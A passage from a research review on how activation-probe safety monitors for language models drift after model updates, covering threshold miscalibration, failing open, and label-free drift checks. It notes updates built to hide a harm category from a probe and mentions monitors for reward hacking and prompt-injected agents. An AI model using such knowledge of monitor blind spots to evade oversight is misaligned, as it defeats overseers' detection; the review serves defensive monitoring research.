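| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.27 |

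For the Qwen and Phi chat models, the overall FPR barely moved after the update, but the probes flagged more than twice as many of these prompts as before. Both cells count as "within" in the main results. The Qwen update also changed the standing instructions in the chat format, which may explain the increase there, but the Phi update kept its format.

At a middle layer of Mistral-7B, the base-to-chat update raised the probe's false alarm rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 5.3% to 48.0%. These prompts are innocent questions asked in alarming words. The share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged also rose, from 42% to 90%.

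According to Shire and Kim's summary, the probes Tsatsos carried over from base models flagged more harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the distilled models than on the originals. This is some independent evidence for the direction of the change, but he used the default threshold rather than one set for a particular FPR, so his result can't show how far a probe's FPR drifts from its target.

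### How far the results generalise

Eight of the nine cells in the first part of the study crossed the limits, but only three of nine did in the second. The second part deserves more weight as an estimate of how often this happens, because Shire and Kim chose its updates by a rule they had written down before they had any test scores. No written rule survives for the first part, and they set the limits of half and double after seeing the first scores from that part.

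The gap could have several other causes. The first part mostly covers updates that turn base models into chat models, while the second mostly covers updates to models that already follow instructions. The datasets overlap only partly, and the inputs in the first part are bare text. These differences occur together, so the study can't separate their effects.

In seven of the 11 cells that crossed the limits, neither the chat format nor any of the configuration settings that Shire and Kim compared had changed, so the new weights must have moved the scores. This is good evidence that new weights alone can invalidate a threshold. However, all seven are base-to-chat updates from the first part, which makes them less informative about ordinary practice. A company that deploys a chat model would normally train its probe on a chat model and use prompts in the chat format.

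The closest match to that practice is an update between instruction-following models that keeps the same format. Six cells fit this description, all in the second part, and only one, the Mistral update that failed open, crossed the limits. Four of the other five are late training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu-3, where the FPR ratio stayed between 0.78 and 1.06, so a developer who makes a small change late in training may see little drift. But new releases sometimes change the format, and two of the three updates that did so failed closed.

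Four of the ten cells classified as failing closed are close calls, because the range covering 95% of the splits includes ratios below 2. The ratio also varies by layer. The main results use the layer where the probe best separated the classes on the old model. Across all the layers Shire and Kim tested in the first part, the FPR at least doubled or at least halved in about two-thirds of the cell-layer combinations. For the Mistral base update from v0.1 to v0.2, the ratio was 1.01 at the chosen layer but 2.89 at the worst one.

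The 18 cells are also less independent than they look, because several share a model. Three of them start from Llama-3-8B, for example. The models were all small by current standards, with at most 9 billion parameters, and every probe was trained on one of two public safety datasets. Nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model, and these results can't be used to predict whether larger models would be more or less stable.

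### Evidence from other studies

*The Base Case* (2026), an anonymous submission for peer review from a separate group, tested probes on successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and on fine-tuned versions of the final models. As Shire and Kim describe it, the study set thresholds for a 5% FPR and found that the probes kept their rankings while the FPR at the old threshold drifted. Updates to a model that had already been through post-training moved the threshold less than updates to a base model did. This agrees with the small changes in the late OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 steps, and it makes it less likely that the difference between the two parts of Shire and Kim's study came only from their choice of updates.

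Compressing a model can also move a probe's scores. By Shire and Kim's account again, *Frozen Input-Harm Probes under Compression* (2026), another anonymous submission, found that a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after 2:4 pruning, which sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero. The probe's TPR fell too, so this is a second example of missed detections. The study also found that a probe can keep its AUROC on a compressed model that no longer refuses harmful requests, so the probe may still detect information about harm that the model has stopped acting on.

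The evidence of missed detections is stronger for models fine-tuned on harmful examples. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, frozen probes kept AUROCs between 0.750 and 0.995 on such models, but in many cases their accuracy at the old threshold was about one-third. A probe that flags nothing would score the same on the test set, which had 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts. These probes read the last token, as did the probes that failed open more often when Shire and Kim repeated the second part of their study. The training data and the choice of token could both have contributed, but no study has yet varied them separately.

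## What reports of successful probe transfer leave unmeasured

When researchers report that an old probe still works on an updated model, they usually mean that its AUROC has barely changed. A stable AUROC doesn't show whether the old threshold still gives the intended error rates. Shire and Kim measured both on the same probes. In the first part of their study, the false positive rate had at least doubled or at least halved in about two-thirds of the cases that passed an AUROC check. Few other transfer studies measured anything that could reveal such a change.

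### How transfer studies treat the threshold

Three of the main transfer studies rely mostly on AUROC. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes after fine-tuning and after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it needs fewer resources to run. Tsatsos moved probes from base models to their distilled and chat versions. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) moved probes between models that different companies had trained separately. An ordinary probe can't be transferred between such models because their coordinates are unrelated. Bakker and Louizos therefore described each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of 300 to 600 reference examples, called anchors. Each prompt gets one number per anchor in every model, so the same probe fits models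 of any size.

*Fighting the Drift* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, follows probes through the training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B. Shire and Kim describe it and two studies that used other measures. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) reports the accuracy of probes trained on the base model Qwen2.5-7B and applied to its chat version. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) reports F1, which combines precision and TPR, for a monitor moved between models with different fine-tuned add-ons. Tsatsos also cites *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025), which found that probes trained on base models often transfer to the chat versions.

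The entries for the last four studies in this table follow the descriptions by Shire and Kim and by Tsatsos.

| Study | What changed | Metric | Threshold | FPR and TPR at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | quantisation, LoRA fine-tuning | AUROC; recall at 1% and 5% FPR | chosen to give the target FPR | no FPR |
| Tsatsos | base model to distilled or chat version | AUROC | default score of zero, in one test | FPR on alarming benign prompts only |
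| Bakker and Louizos | one model to another; LoRA fine-tuning | AUROC; recall at 10% FPR | none in the main results | not in the main results |
| *Fighting the Drift* | successive training stages | AUROC; TPR at 1% FPR | chosen to give the target FPR | none described |
| Das and Fioretto | base model to chat version | accuracy | not described | none described |
| Wilhelm and colleagues | fine-tuned add-ons | F1 | probability of 0.5 | none described |
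| Shrivastava and Holtzman | base model to chat version | not described | not described | none described |

None of the seven entries reports both error rates at a threshold set before the update. *The Base Case* and *Frozen Input-Harm Probes under Compression*, two other anonymous submissions, tested old thresholds. According to Shire and Kim, both found that the probe's error rates or flag rates had changed.

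### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Recall (another name for TPR) at 1% FPR is usually computed with a new threshold for each model. For an updated model, a researcher normally scores the test prompts with that model, finds the cut-off that 1% of the benign prompts reach, and counts the harmful prompts at or above it. This calculation doesn't use the old threshold T, so it doesn't test how the probe performs at T, even if T was set for a 1% FPR.

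An update that keeps the scores in the same order leaves AUROC and recall at every FPR unchanged, because both depend only on that order. The error rates of the probe in use can still change, because its threshold stays at T. In the running example, where T is 2.326, suppose an update lowers every score by 1. The cut-off for a 1% FPR falls to 1.326 and recall at 1% FPR is still 75%, but the probe in use catches only 37% of harmful prompts at T. If the update instead raises every score by 1, recall at 1% FPR is again 75%, but the probe in use flags 9% of benign prompts.

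After a real model update, recall at 1% FPR can move in the opposite direction from the TPR at the old threshold. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from base Mistral-7B to its chat version, recall at 1% FPR fell slightly, while the TPR at the old threshold doubled.

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) reported TPR at the threshold that gives a 1% FPR on each test set's benign prompts, so results on two test sets can refer to different thresholds even when the model is the same. A deployed probe normally has one threshold for everything it reads. When they applied their probes to fine-tuned versions of a model, they reported only AUROC.

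Duan doesn't say which model's benign prompts set the cut-off for the recall figures. If it was the updated model, the figures measure ranking among the highest scores. If it was the original model, they are TPRs at an old threshold, with no matching FPR. A fall in TPR could then mean that the probe had become worse at ranking, or that all its scores had dropped, which would also reduce false alarms.

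Recall at a low FPR is still useful, because it reveals ranking losses that look small in AUROC. Bakker and Louizos report that their transferred probes kept, on average, at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the monitored model, but that losses were larger in recall at 10% FPR. When the task was to detect unsafe answers to prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, AUROC was 0.949 for probes trained on the monitored model and 0.864 for transferred ones. If the scores of the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, those AUROCs would correspond to a recall of 85% and 61% at a 10% FPR. At a 1% FPR, recall would be 49% and 22%, so the transferred probe would miss far more unsafe answers even if its threshold were set to give exactly that FPR.

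### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy and F1 depend on a threshold, so they can change when the threshold becomes outdated, but they also change for other reasons. In the running example, suppose half of all prompts are harmful and the probe flags any prompt with a probability of at least 50%, which puts the threshold at a score of 1.5. F1 is 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR).

| Change | FPR | TPR | AUROC | Accuracy | F1 |
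|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7% | 93% | 0.983 | 93% | 93% |
| every score down by 1 | 0.6% | 69% | 0.983 | 84% | 81% |
| every score up by 1 | 31% | 99% | 0.983 | 84% | 86% |
| only harmful scores down, by 0.82 | 7% | 75% | 0.938 | 84% | 83% |

Accuracy falls to 84% in all three cases. In one, the probe misses nearly a third of harmful prompts, and in another it flags nearly a third of benign ones. In the third, the probe has become worse at ranking harmful prompts above benign ones, and changing the threshold can't fully fix that.

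The base rate matters too. If only 1% of prompts are harmful, the same probe has an F1 of 22% before any update. Its accuracy is still 93%, and if every score then falls by 1, accuracy rises to 99% because there are fewer false alarms, even though the TPR falls from 93% to 69%.

This makes Das and Fioretto's result hard to interpret. Shire and Kim report that the accuracy of Das and Fioretto's probes fell at most layers between base Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version. For the same update, Shire and Kim found that their own probe's AUROC rose by 0.004 and its FPR rose by a factor of 1.6, which is within their limits. The two results are compatible because Das and Fioretto's probes had a different task, protecting private information. But the drop in those probes' accuracy could have come from worse ranking, a shift in the scores or both.

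Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor looks for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Some fine-tuned models may do this more often than others. That difference in base rate would change the monitor's F1 even if its FPR and TPR were the same on every model.

### Duan's benchmark

Duan's main finding was that ranking itself often fails after fine-tuning. Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Five were forms of quantisation. Three were LoRA fine-tunes on general instructions, refusing unsafe requests, and rewriting text to remove personal information. Another three were the same fine-tunes with the added weights merged into the original ones. The last used the refusal data for QLoRA, which trains LoRA weights on top of a quantised model.

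There were probes for four tasks:

- recognising harmful prompts from WildGuardMix
- finding personal information in text
- telling the unsafe prompts in XSTest from the harmless ones that sound similar
- recognising high-stakes situations in artificial prompts written from templates

Each probe read the last token of the prompt, in the model's chat format. Duan tested every probe at six layers and trained it five times on different samples of the training prompts. This design gives 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells. Three of the quantised versions were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520.

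Before the full run, Duan set two criteria for failure. A "big drop" is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an "operational failure" is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update. Probes needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the original model to be included, and all 2,520 met that threshold.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
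| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Big drops occurred in 1.9% of the 840 quantisation cells. The contrast with fine-tuning held when Duan varied the cut-off for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07. The share stayed below 7% for quantisation and above 35% for each kind of fine-tuning.

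The task mattered almost as much as the update. These figures combine quantisation and fine-tuning, with 630 cells for each task.

| Probe's task | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Median change in recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
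| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but median recall at 1% FPR fell by nearly 12 points. The recall figures are rough because each task had at most 1,000 prompts, with 30% kept for testing. That left only about 150 benign test prompts, so a 1% FPR corresponds to one or two prompts.

The benchmark is also smaller than its cell count suggests, because the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight separate training runs, four per model. Merging LoRA weights hardly changes what a model computes, and the merged and unmerged versions failed in almost exactly the same cells, so they don't count as separate runs. Training LoRA again with different random seeds gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring. QLoRA's higher failure rate may partly reflect its training data, because Duan used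 it only with the refusal data, while the LoRA figure averages over three datasets.

Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information the probes needed rather than erased it. Duan trained new probes on the updated model in 42 of the cells, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Shire and Kim saw much smaller ranking losses. At their chosen layer, the median fall in AUROC over nine LoRA runs was about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037. They report that ordinary probes in Bakker and Louizos's tests lost between 0.051 and 0.097 under LoRA, averaged over layers, and say they can't explain the difference. Part of the difference is probably due to their choosing the layer where the probe worked best, while the other two studies included weaker layers. They also trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, compared with about 600 or fewer in Duan's study, and averaged activations over many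 tokens instead of reading only the last.

A developer who fine-tunes a model therefore has good reason to check AUROC. The quantisation result needs more care because it is the most likely to persuade a developer to skip further checks. Duan calls quantisation lower-risk and recommends spot checks, but a median AUROC change of −0.002 could occur whether the FPR stayed at 1% or rose to 9%, and the study doesn't show which happened.

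### Tsatsos's successful transfer

Tsatsos found small changes in AUROC but a large change in flags on the same prompts. The prompts come from OR-Bench, a benchmark for models that refuse too readily, and he used none of them in training. He tested how well each probe ranked 655 toxic prompts above 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful.

| Base model | AUROC before | Change on distilled model | Change on chat model |
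|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | −0.010 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | +0.042 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | +0.011 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | −0.015 | +0.011 |

He concludes that the probes can be reused on these models, and the evidence supports this well for ranking. But at the default threshold of zero, the probes flagged between 38% and 68% of benign prompts that sound alarming on the distilled models, up from between 29% and 42% on the base models. The prompts, probes and threshold were the same, so the new models' activations must have caused the increase.

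Tsatsos doesn't report the TPR on the distilled models at this threshold, but it can be roughly estimated. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 that flags 42% of benign prompts should flag about 70% of toxic ones. This matches his measurement for base Qwen2.5-14B, and the same calculation comes close for the other three base models. If the AUROC stayed at 0.70 and the probe flagged 68% of benign prompts, it would flag about 89% of toxic ones. The probes on the distilled models therefore probably caught more toxic prompts as well, much as in Shire and Kim's cases of failing closed.

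This is weaker evidence of threshold drift than it may look, because nobody had set the threshold of zero to give a particular FPR and these benign prompts are among the hardest for a probe. On the base models, the same probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca, but there is no matching figure for the distilled models. It is also unclear whether flags doubled in any one family, because Tsatsos gives only the range for the distilled models.

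A classifier that saw only the text of the prompts, not the model's activations, had an AUROC of 0.640 on the same test. The probe from Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.669 before the transfer and 0.711 after, so the transfer preserved performance that was not much better than the text-only classifier's.

An old probe's AUROC can also rise after fine-tuning but remain below that of a newly trained probe. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the old probe's AUROC rose by 0.053 to 0.755, but a new probe trained on that model reached 0.815. The chat model separated the two kinds of prompt more clearly, and the old probe captured only part of the improvement. *Fighting the Drift* makes this comparison at every training stage. According to Shire and Kim, most of the gap it found appeared after supervised fine-tuning.

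### How often an AUROC check misses drift

To estimate how often this happens, Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria to probes whose error rates they had measured at the old threshold. Their check flags a big drop or an operational failure. They used the average AUROC of five probes in each case, while Duan judged each probe separately.

In their main experiment, the check raised no alarm in any of the 18 cells, although the FPR had changed by at least a factor of two in 11 of them. They also applied the check to every layer tested in the first part of the study, giving 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. In an average split of the benign prompts, the FPR had changed by at least a factor of two in about 103 of these. The check caught two of the 103 (1.9%) and raised no false alarms. In the separate LoRA experiment, it caught 4.3% of the damaged cases.

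For someone reading a report of successful transfer, the share of passing cases that have drifted matters more than the share of damaged cases that the check misses, which is about 98% here. Of the 156 cases, 154 passed the check, and the threshold had drifted in about 101 of those (66%). In the main experiment, all 18 cells passed, and 11 of them (61%) had drifted.

A stricter AUROC limit probably wouldn't help much. Across the 156 cases, the correlation between the fall in AUROC and the change in FPR was 0.37, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.67, so there may be no relationship. No limit could catch the six main cells that failed closed while their AUROC rose.

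Neither 66% nor 98% is an estimate for the literature as a whole. The 66% comes from the first part of Shire and Kim's study, and many of the 156 cases come from neighbouring layers of the same model, so they are not independent. In the second part, only three of nine passes hid drift.

The 98% would probably be lower in a study like Duan's. Ranking barely changed in most of Shire and Kim's cases, so an AUROC check had almost nothing to detect. The same criteria flagged over 40% of Duan's fine-tuning cells. If the threshold had also drifted in some of those cells, the AUROC check would have caught them, but because of the change in ranking rather than the threshold drift.

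Shire and Kim do not report how many published transfer results hide drift, and neither do Duan, Tsatsos, or Bakker and Louizos. Nobody could work out the number from published AUROCs alone, because probes with the same AUROC can have very different error rates.

### The case for measuring AUROC

Most of these studies test whether the new model still contains the information the probe needs, in a form the probe can use, and AUROC is the right measure for that. A new threshold can restore the intended FPR if the probe's ranking is intact, but no threshold will make the probe useful if the ranking has collapsed. AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate or on how many false alarms a developer will accept, so it is easier to compare across tasks than accuracy or F1.

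Bakker and Louizos wanted to know whether separately trained models organise information in similar ways. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and coordinates, so an ordinary probe from one will run on the other, but it performs no better than chance. Probes that used the anchors transferred well, which is good evidence of a shared structure whether or not the thresholds carried over.

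Several of the studies warn against reusing an old probe without rechecking it. According to Shire and Kim, Das and Fioretto advise retraining probes after fine-tuning and recalibrating them after model updates. Duan recommends re-testing probes after any fine-tuning and built a tool that predicts which ones will lose AUROC, but says the tool must not replace measurement on the updated model. Tsatsos tells anyone who deploys a probe to recalibrate it and measure its FPR on their own data, but he recommends new thresholds for each new dataset, not for each new model. A developer could follow that advice when first deploying the probe and still not check it after a model update.

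Some of the practical claims go beyond what was measured. Bakker and Louizos conclude that reusing a validated probe can reduce repeated labelling, tuning and validation. Their results support the claim about labelling, but a developer would still have to check the threshold on each new model. Duan reports that none of the probes repaired in the study needed score calibration, but counted a repair as successful if it restored AUROC. Ordinary score calibration can't change AUROC because it keeps the scores in the same order, so this test could not have shown a need for it.

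Future transfer studies could fill most of this gap with little extra work. Researchers who compute AUROC before and after an update already have both models' scores on the same labelled prompts. They can set T from the old model's scores on separate benign prompts, then report the FPR and TPR at T on each model. They would need many more benign prompts than Duan had, because even with 5,000, only about 50 would score above a threshold set for a 1% FPR.

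## Detecting drift after an update

A developer with the new model can find out within minutes whether a frozen probe's false-alarm rate has changed, using only the benign prompts that set the old threshold. Measuring missed attacks is harder because it requires labelled harmful prompts.

### Counting flags on stored benign prompts

Shire and Kim recommend scoring the stored benign prompts on the new model after every update and measuring how many reach the old threshold T. This takes one pass through the model and needs no new labels. It does require the prompts, so a team that kept only the old scores, or deleted the prompts for privacy, has to collect new ones.

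At a 1% FPR, a probe flags about ten of 1,000 benign prompts. If the prompts are a fresh random sample, that count has a standard deviation of about 3.

| Flags in 1,000 prompts | Chance if the FPR is still 1% | Chance if it has doubled to 2% | Chance if it has halved to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 5% | 85% | under 0.01% |
| 5 or fewer | 7% | under 0.01% | 62% |
| 0 | 0.004% | under 0.001% | 0.7% |

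The flag count usually reveals a doubling but often misses a halving, because a halving gives five flags on average, and five or fewer also occur 7% of the time when nothing has changed. Zero flags is strong evidence that the probe has failed open. In the Mistral chat update that halved detection, the FPR fell to about 0.055%, so 1,000 prompts would give at most one flag about 89% of the time.

A halving of the rate is much easier to detect with more prompts. With 5,000 prompts, the expected count falls from 50 to 25. The chance of a count of 35 or fewer is about 2% at the old rate and 98% at the new one.

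The table assumes that T flagged exactly 1% of all benign traffic on the old model, but T also came from a sample, which adds noise. Suppose the developer set T at the tenth-highest of 1,000 old scores and then tests 1,000 fresh prompts. If nothing has changed, each of the highest scores in the combined pool is about equally likely to come from either set. Five or fewer new flags means that at least ten of the top 15 scores are old. The chance of that is 15%, the same as getting at least ten heads in 15 coin tosses, compared with 7% under the table's assumption. Zero flags means that the top ten scores are all old, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

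Gao used an exact version of this calculation on a monitor for AI agents. The threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 safe tasks, so about four of 75 later safe tasks should have exceeded it, but 14 did. The chance of 14 or more was 0.17%, even allowing for noise in the threshold, so the later tasks must have differed from the earlier ones.

Rescoring the same prompts that set T removes much of the noise, because an unchanged model would flag exactly the same ten. The developer can also see which prompts crossed the threshold. If seven of the ten old flags disappear and no new ones appear, that is stronger evidence of drift than the count of three alone. If crossings were equally likely in both directions, all seven would go the same way only 1.6% of the time.

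These calculations require independent prompts. A thousand prompts made by rewording 100 originals contain much less information than a thousand unrelated ones. Gao therefore counted ten attempts at the same task as one case. In one test, on an agent that used a web browser, this left only 23 independent safe tasks. Setting a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence takes at least 29. A 5% rate takes 59, and by the same formula a 1% rate takes 299. With too few tasks for even the 10% rate, the monitor had no usable threshold and raised no alarms. That result could be mistaken for a perfect false-alarm record, so a developer who sees zero flags after an update should check that the probe is still running properly.

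The stored set should include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and flags on them should be counted separately. In the Qwen chat update, these flags more than doubled while the overall FPR barely changed.

### Estimating the rate from all the scores

Counting uses only whether each prompt is above T, so it ignores most of the information in the scores. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check uses all of them. It takes the mean and standard deviation of the stored benign prompts' scores on the old model (μ₀ and σ₀) and on the new one (μ₁ and σ₁), treats each set as a bell curve, and compares the areas beyond T:

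G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Here Q(z) is the share of N(0,1) above z. G estimates the new FPR divided by the old one, and the check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The check uses the same quantities as the two-moment model, but computes them from stored prompts and is then tested on different prompts.

In the running example, T is 2.326, μ₀ is 0 and σ₀ is 1. Suppose the update raises the mean to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 1.1. T is then (2.326 − 0.3)/1.1 = 1.84 standard deviations above the mean, and the area beyond T is 3.3%, up from 1%. G is therefore 3.3, and the check raises an alarm. If the mean instead falls to −0.3 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the area beyond T is 0.43%, so G is 0.43, which also raises an alarm.

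If the scores follow a bell curve, estimating the FPR from 1,000 of them gives a standard error of about 16% of its value, compared with 32% for counting ten flags. Counting would need almost four times as many prompts to be as precise. The advantage matters most when the stored set is small. With 200 prompts, a developer expects only two flags, and Shire and Kim found that at that size the estimated-rate check separated damaged cases from undamaged ones better than counting did.

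The check can fail when only a small group of prompts shifts. Suppose 2% of benign prompts, perhaps legitimate questions about computer security, jump to a score of 3 while the rest stay where they were. The true FPR triples to about 3%. But the overall mean rises only to 0.06 and the standard deviation to 1.08, so G is about 1.8 and the check does not detect the change. The number of flagged prompts would rise from ten to about 30. Since counting flags uses the same scores, a developer may as well run both checks.

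The bell curve can also exaggerate a fall in the FPR. Shire and Kim tested the check on artificial updates that moved every score by the same amount. It flagged 95% of the damaging shifts but cleared only 57% of the others, and at least 80% of its false alarms came from downward shifts. One possible reason is that benign scores had more high values than a bell curve in eight of the nine cases, so the true FPR should fall less than the formula implies. This explanation failed one of Shire and Kim's four tests, so it remains uncertain. Counting raised fewer false alarms on the downward shifts.

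### How well the label-free checks work

Shire and Kim compared several checks on the 156 cases from the first part of their study. About 103 of these were damaged, meaning the FPR on separate benign prompts had risen or fallen by at least a factor of two. Sensitivity is the share of damaged cases that a check flags, and specificity is the share of undamaged cases that it clears.

| Check | Sensitivity | Specificity |
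|---|---|---|
| AUROC, using Duan's criteria | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Estimated-rate check | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Direct count | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.966 | 0.543 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.479 | above 0.898 |

Only the AUROC check in the table needs labelled prompts. The direct count and the estimated-rate check perform about equally well, and the small differences between them mean little without margins of error. Even the direct count is sometimes wrong, because it uses different benign prompts from those used to determine whether a case was damaged.

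When a check raises no alarm, the probe is probably undamaged, but this is not certain. The estimated-rate check raised no alarm in about 56 of the 156 cases, and the probe was damaged in about eight or nine of those (15%). The check's sensitivity was 0.860 at the nine layers that a developer would have chosen for the probe, a little lower than over all layers.

Alarms are less trustworthy when damage is rare. About two-thirds of these cases were damaged, so almost 95% of the estimated-rate check's alarms were correct. If only one update in ten caused damage, about half of the check's alarms would be false. That rate is tolerable if an alarm only leads the developer to test more prompts, but not if it automatically blocks a release.

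The check also worked well in most of the LoRA experiment, with a sensitivity of 0.959 and a specificity of 0.988. It found only 11% of the damaged cases among the Alpaca runs, but there were fewer than two such cases on average. When Shire and Kim removed the test prompts that had appeared in the HH-harmless training data, specificity on the safety runs dropped to 0.784, and they don't know why.

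The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between two sets of scores. It compares the shares of old and new scores at or below each possible value and takes the largest gap. With 1,000 scores in each set, a gap of about six percentage points is significant at the usual 5% level. In the running example, raising every benign score by 0.2 opens a gap of eight points, although the FPR rises only from 1% to 1.7%. The test therefore often flags harmless changes. It can also miss a harmful one, since tripling the FPR from 1% to 3% by moving only a few prompts past T opens a gap of two points.

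Average thresholded confidence is a general method for estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels, from the share of its confidence values above a cut-off. It missed more than half of the damaged cases because of its alarm threshold, a weakness it shared with the probes it was meant to check. It still ranked the cases slightly better than the estimated-rate check, with an AUROC of 0.965 against 0.952.

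### Why similar activations are not reassuring

A developer might instead compare the two models' activations and skip the probe altogether. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be tables of the old and new activations, with a row for each prompt and a column for each coordinate, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the new model arranges the prompts relative to one another just as the old one did, and 0 when the two arrangements have nothing in common.

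CKA subtracts the averages and divides out overall size, so it ignores any shift common to all prompts and any uniform change in scale. These changes can move scores past T without changing their order, so CKA can be exactly 1 while the FPR is far off target. Rotating all the activations also leaves CKA at 1, even though a large rotation can ruin the probe's ranking.

In the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, Shire and Kim found a CKA of at least 0.993 at every layer they tested, but the FPR at the old threshold more than tripled. In the Mistral base-to-chat update, the lowest CKA was 0.918, and the FPR rose from 1% to 15%. A developer who saw either CKA value alone would probably conclude that little had changed.

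### What benign prompts cannot reveal

No check on benign prompts can measure the FNR, however many prompts it uses, because harmful scores can shift while benign scores stay the same. In the running example, if only the harmful mean falls, from 3 to 2, the FNR rises from 25% to 63%, but every calculation based on the benign scores gives the same result as before.

Real updates can also change the two error rates separately, though the clearest example is mild. Shire and Kim found that between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the TPR fell from 74.3% to 69.7% while the FPR barely changed (a ratio of 1.03). In most of their damaged cases, both classes moved in the same direction. A large fall in the FPR is therefore good reason to suspect missed attacks, but attacks can also be missed when the FPR is stable.

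Gao reports a more extreme mismatch between false alarms and detections, with no model update involved. One monitor averaged a model's activations to predict whether an agent would carry out instructions planted by an attacker. Its AUROC over individual attempts was 0.92. At a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of tasks, it flagged none of the 75 tasks with safe attempts and none of the 38 with unsafe ones. With so few tasks, the true detection rate could be as high as 9%, which would still be too low to be useful. Testing the monitor only on safe tasks would have shown no false alarms and missed this failure.

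### Labelled harmful prompts

To measure the FNR, the developer has to score harmful prompts on the new model and count how many fall below T. With 100 prompts and a true TPR of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or 4.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 points. Testing 100 prompts would therefore easily reveal the fall in TPR from 74% to 37% after the Mistral chat update, but not the drop of less than five points between the Qwen models.

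Running the same 100 prompts through both models makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the probe misses 12 prompts that it used to catch and catches 2 that it used to miss, so the TPR falls by 10 points. The standard error of that change is 3.6 points, compared with about 6.4 points with a different 100 prompts for each model.

The developer needs prompts from every category of harm that matters, because the overall TPR may change little even when detection in one category collapses. If a probe still caught 75% of the prompts in a category, it would catch at most one out of ten only about three times in 100,000. Ten prompts per category are therefore enough to detect a total collapse, but the standard error of a TPR estimated from them is about 14 percentage points, so measuring moderate changes takes a hundred or more per category.

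In one test, Shire and Kim built updates to hide a category of harm from the probe. Some of these updates evaded both the AUROC and estimated-rate checks. A later check used 47 to 99 held-out labelled prompts per category. Among the stronger attacks, it caught every one that had cut detection of its category by at least ten points.

Good labelled prompts are hard to collect when the harm is rare. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) discusses this problem for scanners that search records of AI test runs for rule violations. The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of real violations in the labelled set, and finding enough by random sampling takes a lot of reading. Harmful prompts are easier to find for a harmful-request probe, because public datasets and the probe's original training data already contain them. However, the test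 prompts must not have been used to train either the probe or the updated model.

If the developer has labelled prompts from both classes, they can also calculate AUROC, which helps show whether the TPR fell because the probe ranks prompts less accurately or because the scores moved relative to T.

All of this is still needed even if the threshold had a statistical guarantee before the update. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that score an answer as a model writes it and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The alarm can stop the answer or send it to a stronger checker or a human. The developer chooses a limit on either false alarms or missed detections, and the method uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps the average error rate within that limit.

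To limit missed detections, the method needs labelled unsafe examples. If the monitor misses a share R of n such examples, the threshold is acceptable when

(nR + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

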